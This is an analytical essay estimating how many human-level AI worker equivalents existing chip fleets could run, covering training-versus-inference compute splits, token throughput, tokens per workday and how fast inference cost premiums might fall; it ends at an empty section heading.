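An AI company could in principle devote nearly all its chips to developing better models. One reason not to is revenue. Another is that a company can often get the same quality of output by using more compute for training and less for inference, or the other way round. It can train a smaller model for longer, as Meta did with Llama 3 70B, or have a less thoroughly trained model try a problem many times and pick the best attempt.

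Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a company minimizes its total computation by using comparable amounts for training and inference. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of computation to train a model and 100 units to run it for customers. If ten times as much training would let it serve the same customers equally well with a tenth of the inference, it could use 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 units to 20. By the same reasoning, a company that starts with 100 units of training and 1 of inference could reduce its total by training less and using more inference.

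The exchange rate doesn't have to be one to one. Let T be the computation used for training and I the computation used for inference, and suppose that multiplying T by 10^β allows the company to divide I by 10^α without any loss of quality. A 1 percent increase in training costs 1 percent of T and saves about α/β percent of I. At the cheapest point the cost and the saving are equal, which gives:

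βT = αI, so training's share of the total is α / (α + β)

If ten times as much training cuts inference by a factor of 100, then β is 1 and α is 2, and training should get two-thirds of the computation. A company that splits 300 units evenly can provide the same service with about 283 by raising training from 150 to 189 and cutting inference from 150 to 95. If it starts with 200 units for training and 100 for inference, the same proportional changes raise the total to about 315, so it should keep its original split. The best plan would use ten times as much computation on one side as on the other only if the exchange rate were also about ten to one. A 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson of methods for trading training against inference found rates much closer to one to one.

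However, each method works only over a limited range, typically about a factor of ten. A company that has already cut the compute per query as far as it can may still have so many customers that serving them takes most of its chips. Companies also have to choose how much to train a model before they know how popular it will be.

OpenAI's actual split looks like a good match. In 2025 it used about as much computing power for inference as for research and development, which had taken the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, or about 60 and 40 percent, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*. Z.ai, a smaller Chinese developer, spent $180 million and $10 million, a ratio of 18 to 1.

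Even OpenAI's equal split supports the argument less than it seems to. The argument compares training a model with running it, but research and development also includes experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, OpenAI used considerably more computation to run its models than to train the ones it released.

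Adding the chips that serve customers therefore roughly doubles the number of copies a developer like OpenAI could run on its research chips alone. Counting all of the developer's chips, rather than only the cluster used for the final training run, makes a bigger difference. If the final run used a tenth of the chips, the whole fleet could run about ten times as many copies as the previous section calculated.

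Training and inference also make each other more valuable. In a simple model by Epoch AI, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computation used for inference, T is the computation used for training, and c is around 1. If c is 1, doubling either one doubles output, since doubling I allows twice as many copies to run and doubling T makes each copy more efficient. A company that doubles both gets four times the output from twice the computation, at least until further training stops helping. This gives the leading developers a reason to keep expanding their fleets for both uses.

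### What one developer could use at once

A developer can most easily reassign the chips it already uses for research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. It used a similar number to serve its customers directly, and it could put a new model on those too.

Some chips that run a developer's models are outside its control. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and counting the chips it uses for this might make OpenAI's fleet up to 25 percent larger. The 1.74 million figure excludes them because OpenAI probably can't reassign them to research. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to its models, and its total includes them. They probably provided about a tenth of its computing in 2025.

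Google and Meta have reserves of chips that OpenAI lacks. On Epoch's central estimates, Google used about 740,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for internal work unrelated to DeepMind, such as advertising and search. Meta used about 830,000 for recommender systems and other parts of its main business. Either company could give these chips to its AI lab without buying more or breaking customer contracts, but it would lose some of the systems that bring in its advertising revenue, which at Meta is over $200 billion a year. Google also has chips serving cloud customers, including Anthropic, but reassigning those could break contracts.

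A developer would have to buy or rent everything else. New chips would arrive too late to help in the first weeks. Epoch AI puts the wait at about half a year for an order of up to $1 billion, one to two years for a new data centre, and four to five years for a new chip factory. The quickest source is therefore chips that other people are already using. At the end of 2025, about 10 million H100-equivalents were running outside the five leading labs, serving cloud customers and smaller developers and running recommender systems and scientific models, among other uses.

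Large amounts of computing capacity can change hands quickly if the buyer pays enough. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX handed over the capacity during May and June, even though it owns a competing AI lab. But renting at short notice is expensive. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) puts short-term commitments at $5 billion of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing and infrastructure bill for the third quarter. Anthropic said this capacity cost significantly more than its long-term contracts and was the main reason for its operating loss that quarter. It was paying these prices to serve ordinary customers, when demand for tokens already seemed to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

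A developer that had just built a human-level model could presumably pay more for chips, but the chips' owners would also have more reason to keep them. According to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes, either side can end the Colossus agreements with 90 days' notice. If SpaceX had a comparable model of its own, or expected to have one soon, it could take the chips back within about three months.

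## From chips to tokens to equivalent workers

At the end of 2025, the AI chips running worldwide had the computing power of about 12 to 16 million H100s. Converting this into a number of human-equivalent workers means estimating how many tokens the chips can generate per day, then dividing by the number of tokens needed to match one person's working day. At each step, reasonable assumptions can differ by a factor of 30 or more.

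### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, as it does with text in training, and the chips store the results as the working memory for that conversation. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must fetch the weights and the working memory again for each token. Arithmetic speed limits reading, while writing is limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the circuits that do the calculations.

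Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models both stages for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The rack runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with about 1 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for any one token. Stored at 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second from memory, so reading all the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Different tokens use different weights, so a rack with many users needs nearly all the weights at every step.

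Suppose that each user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens back. To write 1,000 tokens, the rack has to fetch the weights 1,000 times. This takes about 869 milliseconds whether there are 100 users or 800, because a single fetch serves everyone. Each user then adds about 0.5 milliseconds for fetching their own working memory. Users can't share the arithmetic in the same way, and it takes about 1.5 milliseconds for each of them. The rack can do the arithmetic for some users' prompts while it fetches data for other users' answers, so the time to serve B users is roughly whichever of the two takes longer:

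time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B

The rack would write about 109,000 tokens per second in total with 100 users, and about 667,000 with 870. Beyond 870 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so adding users no longer raises the total. With 2,000 users, the rack would write the same total, but each user would wait more than twice as long as with 870. Longer prompts add more arithmetic than fetching, so the rack reaches this limit with fewer users. At 25,000 tokens per prompt, it does so with about 130.

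AI companies probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks all the predictions in one pass. Each fetch of the weights can then produce several tokens. This makes writing about three times as fast for a given number of users but doesn't speed up reading, so the overall gain is less than twofold.

Real hardware is slower than these calculations suggest. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, from a public collection kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. On average, the predictions were five times too high. Epoch got the best fit by assuming that the chips reached 65 percent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their advertised bandwidth, with an extra delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The error was smaller in runs with high output, so for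 a full rack the correction only reduces the estimate from a little over 600,000 tokens per second to about 400,000. But the largest test runs used much less hardware than a full rack, so even the corrected figure is an extrapolation.

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks and 21,000 of a newer version, the GB300. Both use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and together they made up roughly 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that if all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000, and 500 million with prompts of 128,000. The longest prompts are only 16 times the length of the shortest, but output falls 40-fold because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

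Counting the other 60 percent of the world's computing power would raise these figures, though older chips are less efficient. Using a model larger than Kimi K2.6 would lower them. Kimi K2.6 was about as capable as the best models of August 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that it is much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cost 7.5 times as much per token. The stock of chips has also grown since the date these figures cover. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI projected, the range for the end of 2026 would be 1.7 billion to 68 billion tokens per second.

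### How many tokens make a working day

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), Epoch AI made the best-known attempt at the second step. It estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. First, it estimated that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. At an assumed 5 to 30 percent of peak speed, these chips could do about 10^25 FLOP per day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. Second, Epoch multiplied about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for use by other companies' software, which gives 20 trillion. The combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion.

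The number of tokens a person thinks in a day is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that number gives 80 million workers. This assumes that a GPT-5 token is equal to a token of human thought, and Epoch AI saw no good reason to rely on that assumption. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would use, but it needs many more on other tasks.

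The other method measures how many tokens GPT-5 uses to do a person's work. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, has timed people on a set of software tasks. For a task that takes a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output would equal that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined this with the estimate from thinking speed and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the top of the interval is about 750 times the bottom.

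A year later, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, applied the same method to AI research. They assumed that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens per day. They estimated the number of tokens in a researcher's day from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allowed for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

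The two results are similar, but that is weak confirmation, since Chan and colleagues took their method from Epoch AI and started from a similar number of tokens. The 500,000 figure is also open to question because a run on RE-Bench lasts as long as a working day but may not produce a day's work. METR (2026) also warns that problems in AI research benchmarks are often unlike the work at leading companies, where the easy improvements are already in use. Chan and colleagues' estimate holds only if an expert-level system costs about as much to run as today's models, which may not be true of the first ones.

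Milkweed's *Compute as People* works from prices instead of counting tokens. On tasks that models could already do, about $6 of model use replaced an hour of expert labour. Milkweed equated $6 with half an hour's rent for an H100, so the 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 would equal 8 million workers, or about 1 percent of the world's knowledge workers. The result depends heavily on the assumed rent, which works out to about $12 an hour, while large buyers on long contracts were paying around $1.50 in August 2025. At that price, $6 would rent an H100 for four hours, and the same stock would equal only 1 million workers. That estimate is probably too low, because the price of model use also covers the seller's other costs and profit.

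### Counting brains instead

Older estimates divide the available computing power by that of a human brain, without counting tokens. A common guess for the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 per day. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP per day would then match about 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. Epoch AI says this is about 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000.

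Even a factor of 60 exaggerates the difference, because the 116,000 brains run day and night, while the 7 million workers each work eight hours a day. In eight-hour shifts, the same computation would equal about 350,000 workers. That would shrink the gap to a factor of 20 and put the brain-based number just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

In *Counting AGIs*, a project for a 2024 course on AI governance, Stewart Hunter and Taylor showed how much the choice of method matters. Their basic formula divides the available computing power by the amount needed to run one system. They applied it to the largest training run they thought possible by 2030, or to the chips a leading company might have in that year:

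- If the computation per token grows in proportion to the computation used for training, as measured from GPT-3, there would be 7,800 to 90,000 human-level systems.
- If each system needs as much computation as a brain, there would be 22 million.
- If output per chip falls in proportion to the size of the model, there would be 20 to 225 million.
- If the cost of running a model stays flat while training runs grow, there would be 6.1 billion.

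Stewart Hunter and Taylor found the assumption behind the lowest numbers the hardest to justify. Without it, the estimates still differ by a factor of about 300. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether running costs will rise with capability. Stewart Hunter and Taylor also adjusted their results for the possibility that a model needs 10 or 1,000 times as many tokens as a person for the same task. Epoch AI tried to find that factor, instead of guessing it, by measuring token use on real tasks from METR.

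### The world's chips as workers

At 500 million tokens per second, the world's Blackwell chips would generate about 43 trillion tokens per day. Dividing by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day gives 86 million workers. The table repeats the calculation for shorter prompts, and for 5 million tokens per researcher-day, the upper end of Chan and colleagues' range.

| Tokens read and written per request | World output per second | Workers at 500,000 tokens a day | Workers at 5 million tokens a day |
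|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 3.5 billion | 350 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 1.0 billion | 100 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 86 million | 8.6 million |

These workers do eight hours a day, seven days a week. The totals cover every owner's chips and assume that a model the size of Kimi K2.6 is good enough for the work.

The 3.5 billion figure, which seems enough to replace every worker on Earth, wrongly combines numbers from two different kinds of work. The 20 billion tokens per second is the rate for short requests, in which the model reads 8 tokens for every token it writes. The 500,000 tokens per day comes from models working on long research problems. According to a passage from the RE-Bench paper that Milkweed quotes, those models read about 29 million tokens and wrote 499,000 in each eight-hour run, or 58 tokens read for every one written.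 That ratio is between those in the table's last two rows.

The same 29 million tokens are a problem for Chan and colleagues' estimate. If OpenAI's chips had to process all of that text from scratch, 10 trillion tokens per day would be enough for only about 340,000 researchers. How agents read the text determines whether the chips would have to do this.

### Why agents are closer to the low end

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a test, gets the result, and decides what to do next. At each step, the model reads the whole history of the task, which keeps growing. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that the total number of tokens read therefore grows with the square of the number of steps. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a task with 100 steps produces a history of 200,000 tokens, but the model reads about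 10 million in total.

In practice, coding agents read far more tokens than they write. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. The models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, or almost 300 read for each one written. In a typical step, the model had a history of about 119,000 tokens and wrote 214. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for GitHub's Copilot agent, whose median request had 68,000 tokens of context and 247 written. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that coding agents read about 21 times as much per written token as chatbots do when the chips can't reuse earlier work.

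Servers can usually avoid reprocessing text that the model has already read. With prefix caching, a server saves the working memory from one step and loads it for the next, so the chips only process the text added since then. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, 95.7 percent of the tokens read came from the cache. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a corporate project in which the cache supplied 99.3 percent of 15.3 billion tokens. If 95 percent of the reading on RE-Bench came from a cache, a researcher-day would need about 2 million newly processed tokens, counting both reading and writing. OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens would then cover about 5 million researchers, which falls near the bottom of Chan and colleagues' range.

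Caching also changes how Epoch AI's results apply to agents. Its model treats every request as a single exchange, so the rack reads all 128,000 tokens from scratch. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the chips processed only about 12.5 new input tokens for each token they wrote, not far from the 8 in Epoch AI's shortest setting. On that basis, 500 million tokens per second is too low for agents.

Even with caching, a long history slows the chips, because for every token the model writes, they must fetch the working memory for everything that came before. Kimi K2.6 needs about 33 kilobytes of it per token of history, or 3.9 gigabytes for 119,000 tokens. At 30 percent of its advertised bandwidth, a rack can move about 173 terabytes per second. It could therefore write at most about 44,000 tokens per second for agents like these, compared with 400,000 for short requests. All 48,000 racks would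 write about 2 billion tokens per second, equivalent to 350 million workers at 500,000 tokens a day each.

This figure is rough. Speculative decoding could raise it by up to a factor of three, while the arithmetic for new text and the use of a larger model would lower it. It suggests that agents belong in the lower part of the table's range, perhaps a few times above the bottom row. At list prices, rereading cached text also accounted for 60 percent of the cost of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied, even though cached text was priced at about a tenth as much as new text. Writing accounted for only 11 percent.

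Memory size can also limit how many agents a rack serves. After loading the weights, a rack has room for the working memory of about 3,300 agents with histories of this length. If each agent wrote 35 tokens per second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest speed users will accept, the rack could keep about 1,260 of them writing at once. But agents also spend time waiting for commands and other tools, which took up about 60 percent of the time between a user's request and the agent's answer in Zhu and colleagues' data. To keep 1,260 agents writing, the rack would have to hold about 3,150, which would fill nearly all its memory. It could move the working memory of waiting agents to cheaper storage, but would have to load it again each time an agent resumed writing.

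Human-level workers might use the cache better than today's agents. Most of the cache failures in Zhu and colleagues' sessions happened because a person took so long to reply that the server deleted the working memory. Reuse was 84 percent after a user message but 97.5 percent after a tool result. A system that rarely had to wait for a person would avoid many of these failures, but it would probably also take on longer tasks, with longer histories.

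### More copies or faster ones

As Aschenbrenner's essay suggested, a company can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones on the same chips. Large numbers of slow copies share each fetch of the model's weights. To run faster copies, the company spreads the model over more chips and gives each copy a larger share of the bandwidth, but each fetch then serves only a few copies, so total output falls.

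*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) contains the most detailed public calculation of this trade between the number of copies and their speed. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading company rapidly automates AI research. The calculation assumes a hypothetical 2027 inference chip with 200 times the bandwidth of an H100 and 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion weights would take up 5 terabytes. With some memory set aside for other uses, each chip would have room for 440 copies with histories of 20,000 tokens. A thousand chips could therefore run 440,000 copies, each writing 45 tokens per second. If the company instead split the model across groups of ten chips and ran only ten copies on each group, it would have 1,000 copies, each writing 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but total output would fall from about 20 million tokens per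 second to 1.35 million.

The loss is much smaller at moderate speeds. In the forecast for early 2027, the company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second each on 4,000 of these chips. That comes to 69 million tokens per second, compared with about 79 million if it ran as many copies as would fit. The copies would be five times as fast, and the company would lose only about an eighth of its output. Dean did not fully account for communication delays between chips, so the real loss could be larger.

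At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, these copies would equal about 12 million researchers. By the end of 2027 in the forecast, 600,000 copies each write 430 tokens per second, which equals about 45 million researchers at the same rate. Both numbers are within Chan and colleagues' range. In the forecast, the copies use only 6 percent of the company's computing power, because Dean expects the company to run short of computing power for experiments before it runs short of researchers.

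AI companies currently choose speeds near the slow end. The median speed in Zhu and colleagues' sessions was 47 tokens per second for Claude and 34 for Codex, about four to six times the speed of human thought by Epoch AI's measure. Slow speeds make sense for companies with many customers. After building a human-level model, a company might prefer fewer, faster copies for research in which each step depends on the result of the last, because extra copies can't start a step until the previous one is finished.

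Faster writing speeds up only the writing part of a task. If tools take up 60 percent of an agent's time, even a model that wrote instantly would finish its tasks only about 1.7 times as fast. To gain more than that, the company would have to speed up the tools as well, and some, such as long experiments, might not get much faster.

### Work that the count leaves out

All estimates based on tokens or prices count equivalent workers only on tasks that the model can do. Epoch AI notes this limit and does not take its estimate of 7 million to mean that OpenAI could do the jobs of 7 million people. A model may need very few tokens to finish nine of the ten tasks in a job, yet be unable to do the tenth with any number of tokens. Someone else then has to do that task, and the equivalent workers can get no further until it is done.

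The use of AI inside the leading companies shows that a count of equivalent workers can greatly overstate the extra work done. Epoch AI estimated that Meta's 85,000 employees were each using about 1 million output tokens per day in early 2026. By the conversion from RE-Bench, every employee had the equivalent of two extra researchers, 170,000 in total, but nobody has reported that Meta was getting three times as much done. OpenAI reported that the median person in its research department used 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Some of that increase was useful work that nobody would have done before. But it also means that tokens per person can change enormously within months, while Chan and colleagues' method needs that number to be fixed.

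OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents by their running time instead. By mid-August, the research department's agents ran 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. If an agent's day were worth a person's, the department would have had about four times the labour of its human staff alone. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was still a tiny share of what the agents did. OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than such measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time.

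Better test scores won't settle how much of a job a model can do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three collections of realistic office and freelance tasks and finds the tasks too well defined and self-contained to show whether a model could take over a whole profession. Most jobs also involve working out what the task is and noticing when it has changed.

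In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI argued that the buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. That comparison will be much more meaningful once a human-level model exists. But the figure of 500,000 tokens per day was measured on models that could not do all of a professional's work, and the tasks they failed at may take the most tokens.

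## Why the first human-level systems may be few and expensive

The estimates of millions of workers assume that a human-level model will need about as much computation per task as current models do. If it needs 100 times as much, the same chips can do only a hundredth of the work. Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI would fall from 7 million workers to 70,000, and the bottom of its range would fall from 400,000 to 4,000.

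A premium of this size is possible because developers can often get better answers from a model by using more computation each time they run it (inference scaling). If a company first reached human-level performance this way, even an enormous fleet might support few human-level workers.

### How extra computation improves answers

The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out long chains of reasoning, where they can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Many have settings that control how long they reason. A developer can also run a model on the same problem many times and pick the best attempt, or have several agents work in parallel and check each other's results.

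A hundred separate attempts generate about 100 times as many tokens as one, although they can share the working memory for the original prompt. A single chain of reasoning 100 times as long can use even more chip time, because the chips have to fetch a longer history for each new token. It also takes at least 100 times as long to finish, whereas separate attempts can run at the same time.

### Ord's case for a gentler arrival

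Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, makes the most detailed argument that inference scaling would soften the arrival of human-level AI. Ord starts from Amodei's estimate of millions of copies. If a new model's abilities depend on using 100 times as much computation per task, the developer can initially run it on only 1 percent as many tasks as an equally capable model that doesn't need the extra computation.

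The developer could instead run the same number of copies, with each taking 100 times as long. Amodei expected copies to work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so this slowdown would leave them working at between a tenth of human speed and full human speed. The total work per day is the same either way.

Running costs would rise too. With cheap human-level workers, a developer could sell their labour at a large profit and spend the money on chips to run more of them. If each worker cost more than a person, few customers would pay for one, and this cycle couldn't start. Ord thinks researchers might then have time to study human-level systems, and policymakers to see demonstrations, before the systems had much effect on society.

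A whole job would usually need a smaller increase in computation than its hardest parts. Ord notes that a user can spend 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler task. Suppose a job consists of tasks expected to need equal amounts of computation, but a tenth of them turn out to need 100 times as much. The whole job then needs 0.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 times as much, so a fleet could do the work of about an eleventh as many people, instead of a hundredth.

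Using more computation per task also seems to help only up to a point. According to Ord, a tenfold increase can help as much as multiplying pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text) by 3 to 10, but the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. A model far below human level would probably stay there however long it reasoned.

A company could also spend the extra computation during training, by having the model solve problems with long, expensive reasoning and then training it to reach the same answers with less. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way, teaching a neural network to predict the results of a long search through possible moves. Without the search, the finished program had an Elo rating of 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. Its best play still required the extra computation of searching on every move, which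 raised its rating to 5,185.

How much companies will rely on inference scaling depends partly on how well the alternatives work. In OpenAI's launch chart for o1, 100 times as much computation per problem raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord concluded that matching the first gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its computation axis, and that better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more effective. In one comparison, the same increase in computation raised scores more than twice as much with a newer method as with an older one.

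### What a budget buys

The same argument applies to cost. Even if the first human-level systems are expensive, it matters how their cost compares with that of people doing the same work. Epoch AI credits this point to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

OpenAI's expected $50 billion of spending on computing in 2026 is about $5.7 million an hour. If an expert costs $300 an hour and a human-level model costs ten times as much for the same work, the whole budget would buy the work of about 1,900 experts at any one time. Since the model could work 168 hours a week instead of 40, this equals the work of about 8,000 full-time experts. At $6 for an hour of expert work, Milkweed's figure for tasks that models could already do, the same budget would buy the work of about 4 million full-time experts.

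Eight thousand experts would change little in the wider economy, but they would be many times the few hundred researchers that Aschenbrenner counted at a leading company. A developer might be willing to pay ten times the usual wage for researchers it couldn't otherwise hire. However, to get all 8,000 it would have to give up all its other uses of computing, and for some work it would do better to run a weaker model on thousands of times as many tasks.

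### What top performance costs now

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). Costs rose even though prices per token generally fell, because the newer models were larger or wrote much more before answering. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to be easy for people.

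Two more years of this growth would make the best model 9 to 324 times as expensive to run, so a 100-fold premium is well within the range. But the trend is uncertain because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark.

A model can also improve without becoming much more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending per question. But on the mathematics and software benchmarks, frontier progress was only 12 to 14 percent faster than progress at a constant cost. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of running the models. If the last step to human-level AI came from such training, the premium could be small and the first-day jump large.

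In 2026, prices range from $0.01 to $150 per million input tokens depending on the model, a 15,000-fold difference (*Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, 2026). The choice of model also affects how many agents the world's chips could run, though by a smaller factor. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. For cheap models, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion, about 12 times the top of the frontier range. Estimates based on an efficient open model, such as Kimi K2.6, could therefore be ten times too high for a model that costs as much to run as the best of 2026.

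Even those models may be too weak to show what human-level work will cost. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, according to *Our latest work*.

### How quickly a premium could disappear

The main reply to Ord is that a high initial cost would not last. Developers can train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and improve the software that runs them. New chips also do more computation per dollar. In Epoch AI's example, if the cost fell tenfold each year, a task that first cost $50,000 would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

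In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how fast the lowest cost of reaching a given score was falling on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). The annual decline was 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. In early 2025, o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

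An earlier Epoch AI study, with data to February 2025, found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. This measure doesn't account for models that reach a score by writing many more tokens. The fastest declines were also the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure that they would continue. Gundlach and colleagues included the number of tokens and found declines of about 5- to 10-fold a year. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates a larger fall, 30-fold in one year, from a different measure of cost per task.

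If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, the time needed to remove a premium of P is:

years = log P / log r

| Annual fall in cost | Basis | 10-fold premium | 100-fold premium | 1,000-fold premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900-fold | Top of Epoch AI's earlier range | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 1.0 years |
| 30-fold | CatalystNeuro | 0.7 years | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
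| 9-fold | Bottom of Epoch AI's earlier range | 1.0 years | 2.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 5-fold | Low estimate by Gundlach and colleagues | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the premium. At 13-fold a year, each tenfold increase in the premium adds about 11 months, so large errors in the premium change the delay less than one might expect.

The decline slows over time, though. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance initially falls 66 percent per quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it is falling 32 percent per quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the rate slows steadily between those points, a 100-fold premium lasts about 1.4 years and a 10-fold premium about seven months.

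### Whether human-level work would follow the trend

The cost of running the best models can rise even while the cost of older capabilities falls. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which inference becomes ten times cheaper but a small improvement in performance takes 100 times as much of it, so the best model costs ten times as much to run as its predecessor did. The rising trend would help determine how expensive a human-level model was when it arrived, and the falling trend would determine how long it stayed expensive.

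So far, costs have fallen faster for higher levels of performance than for lower ones. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. This suggests a new human-level capability could also become much cheaper soon after it arrives. But these levels are test scores, and small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than on other work. Epoch AI also suspects that models below some size can't be strong general agents, however well developers train them. If so, the cost of human-level work could stop falling while it is still high.

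Finished work also costs more than benchmark answers. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that users also pay for failed attempts, software that checks the results and people who approve them. The reader expected the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. A human-level model should need less of this supervision than current models, but users would still need reasons to trust it.

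Market prices give some support to the slower estimates. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used 21,024 posted prices and 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate that, across the market, the price per token for a fixed level of capability fell by only about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, a 100-fold premium would take about nine years to disappear. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task.

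This is probably too pessimistic for an AI developer, which would look for the cheapest adequate model instead of paying the average market price. Zhu's results for completed tasks also rely on token counts from a single set of measurements in mid-2026, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu says these results can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate.

Zhu found that an existing model's price changed by only about 7 percent a year after release, and that most of the decline in prices came when companies introduced new models. A developer with an expensive human-level model would therefore need to produce a cheaper successor, or find a cheaper way to run the original, before it could use many more workers.

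The wait for a cheaper model could be long and then end abruptly. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that costs on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. If human-level work followed this pattern, there would be few AI workers for a year or so, and then a single new model could suddenly let the same fleet run many more.

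### From price to number of workers

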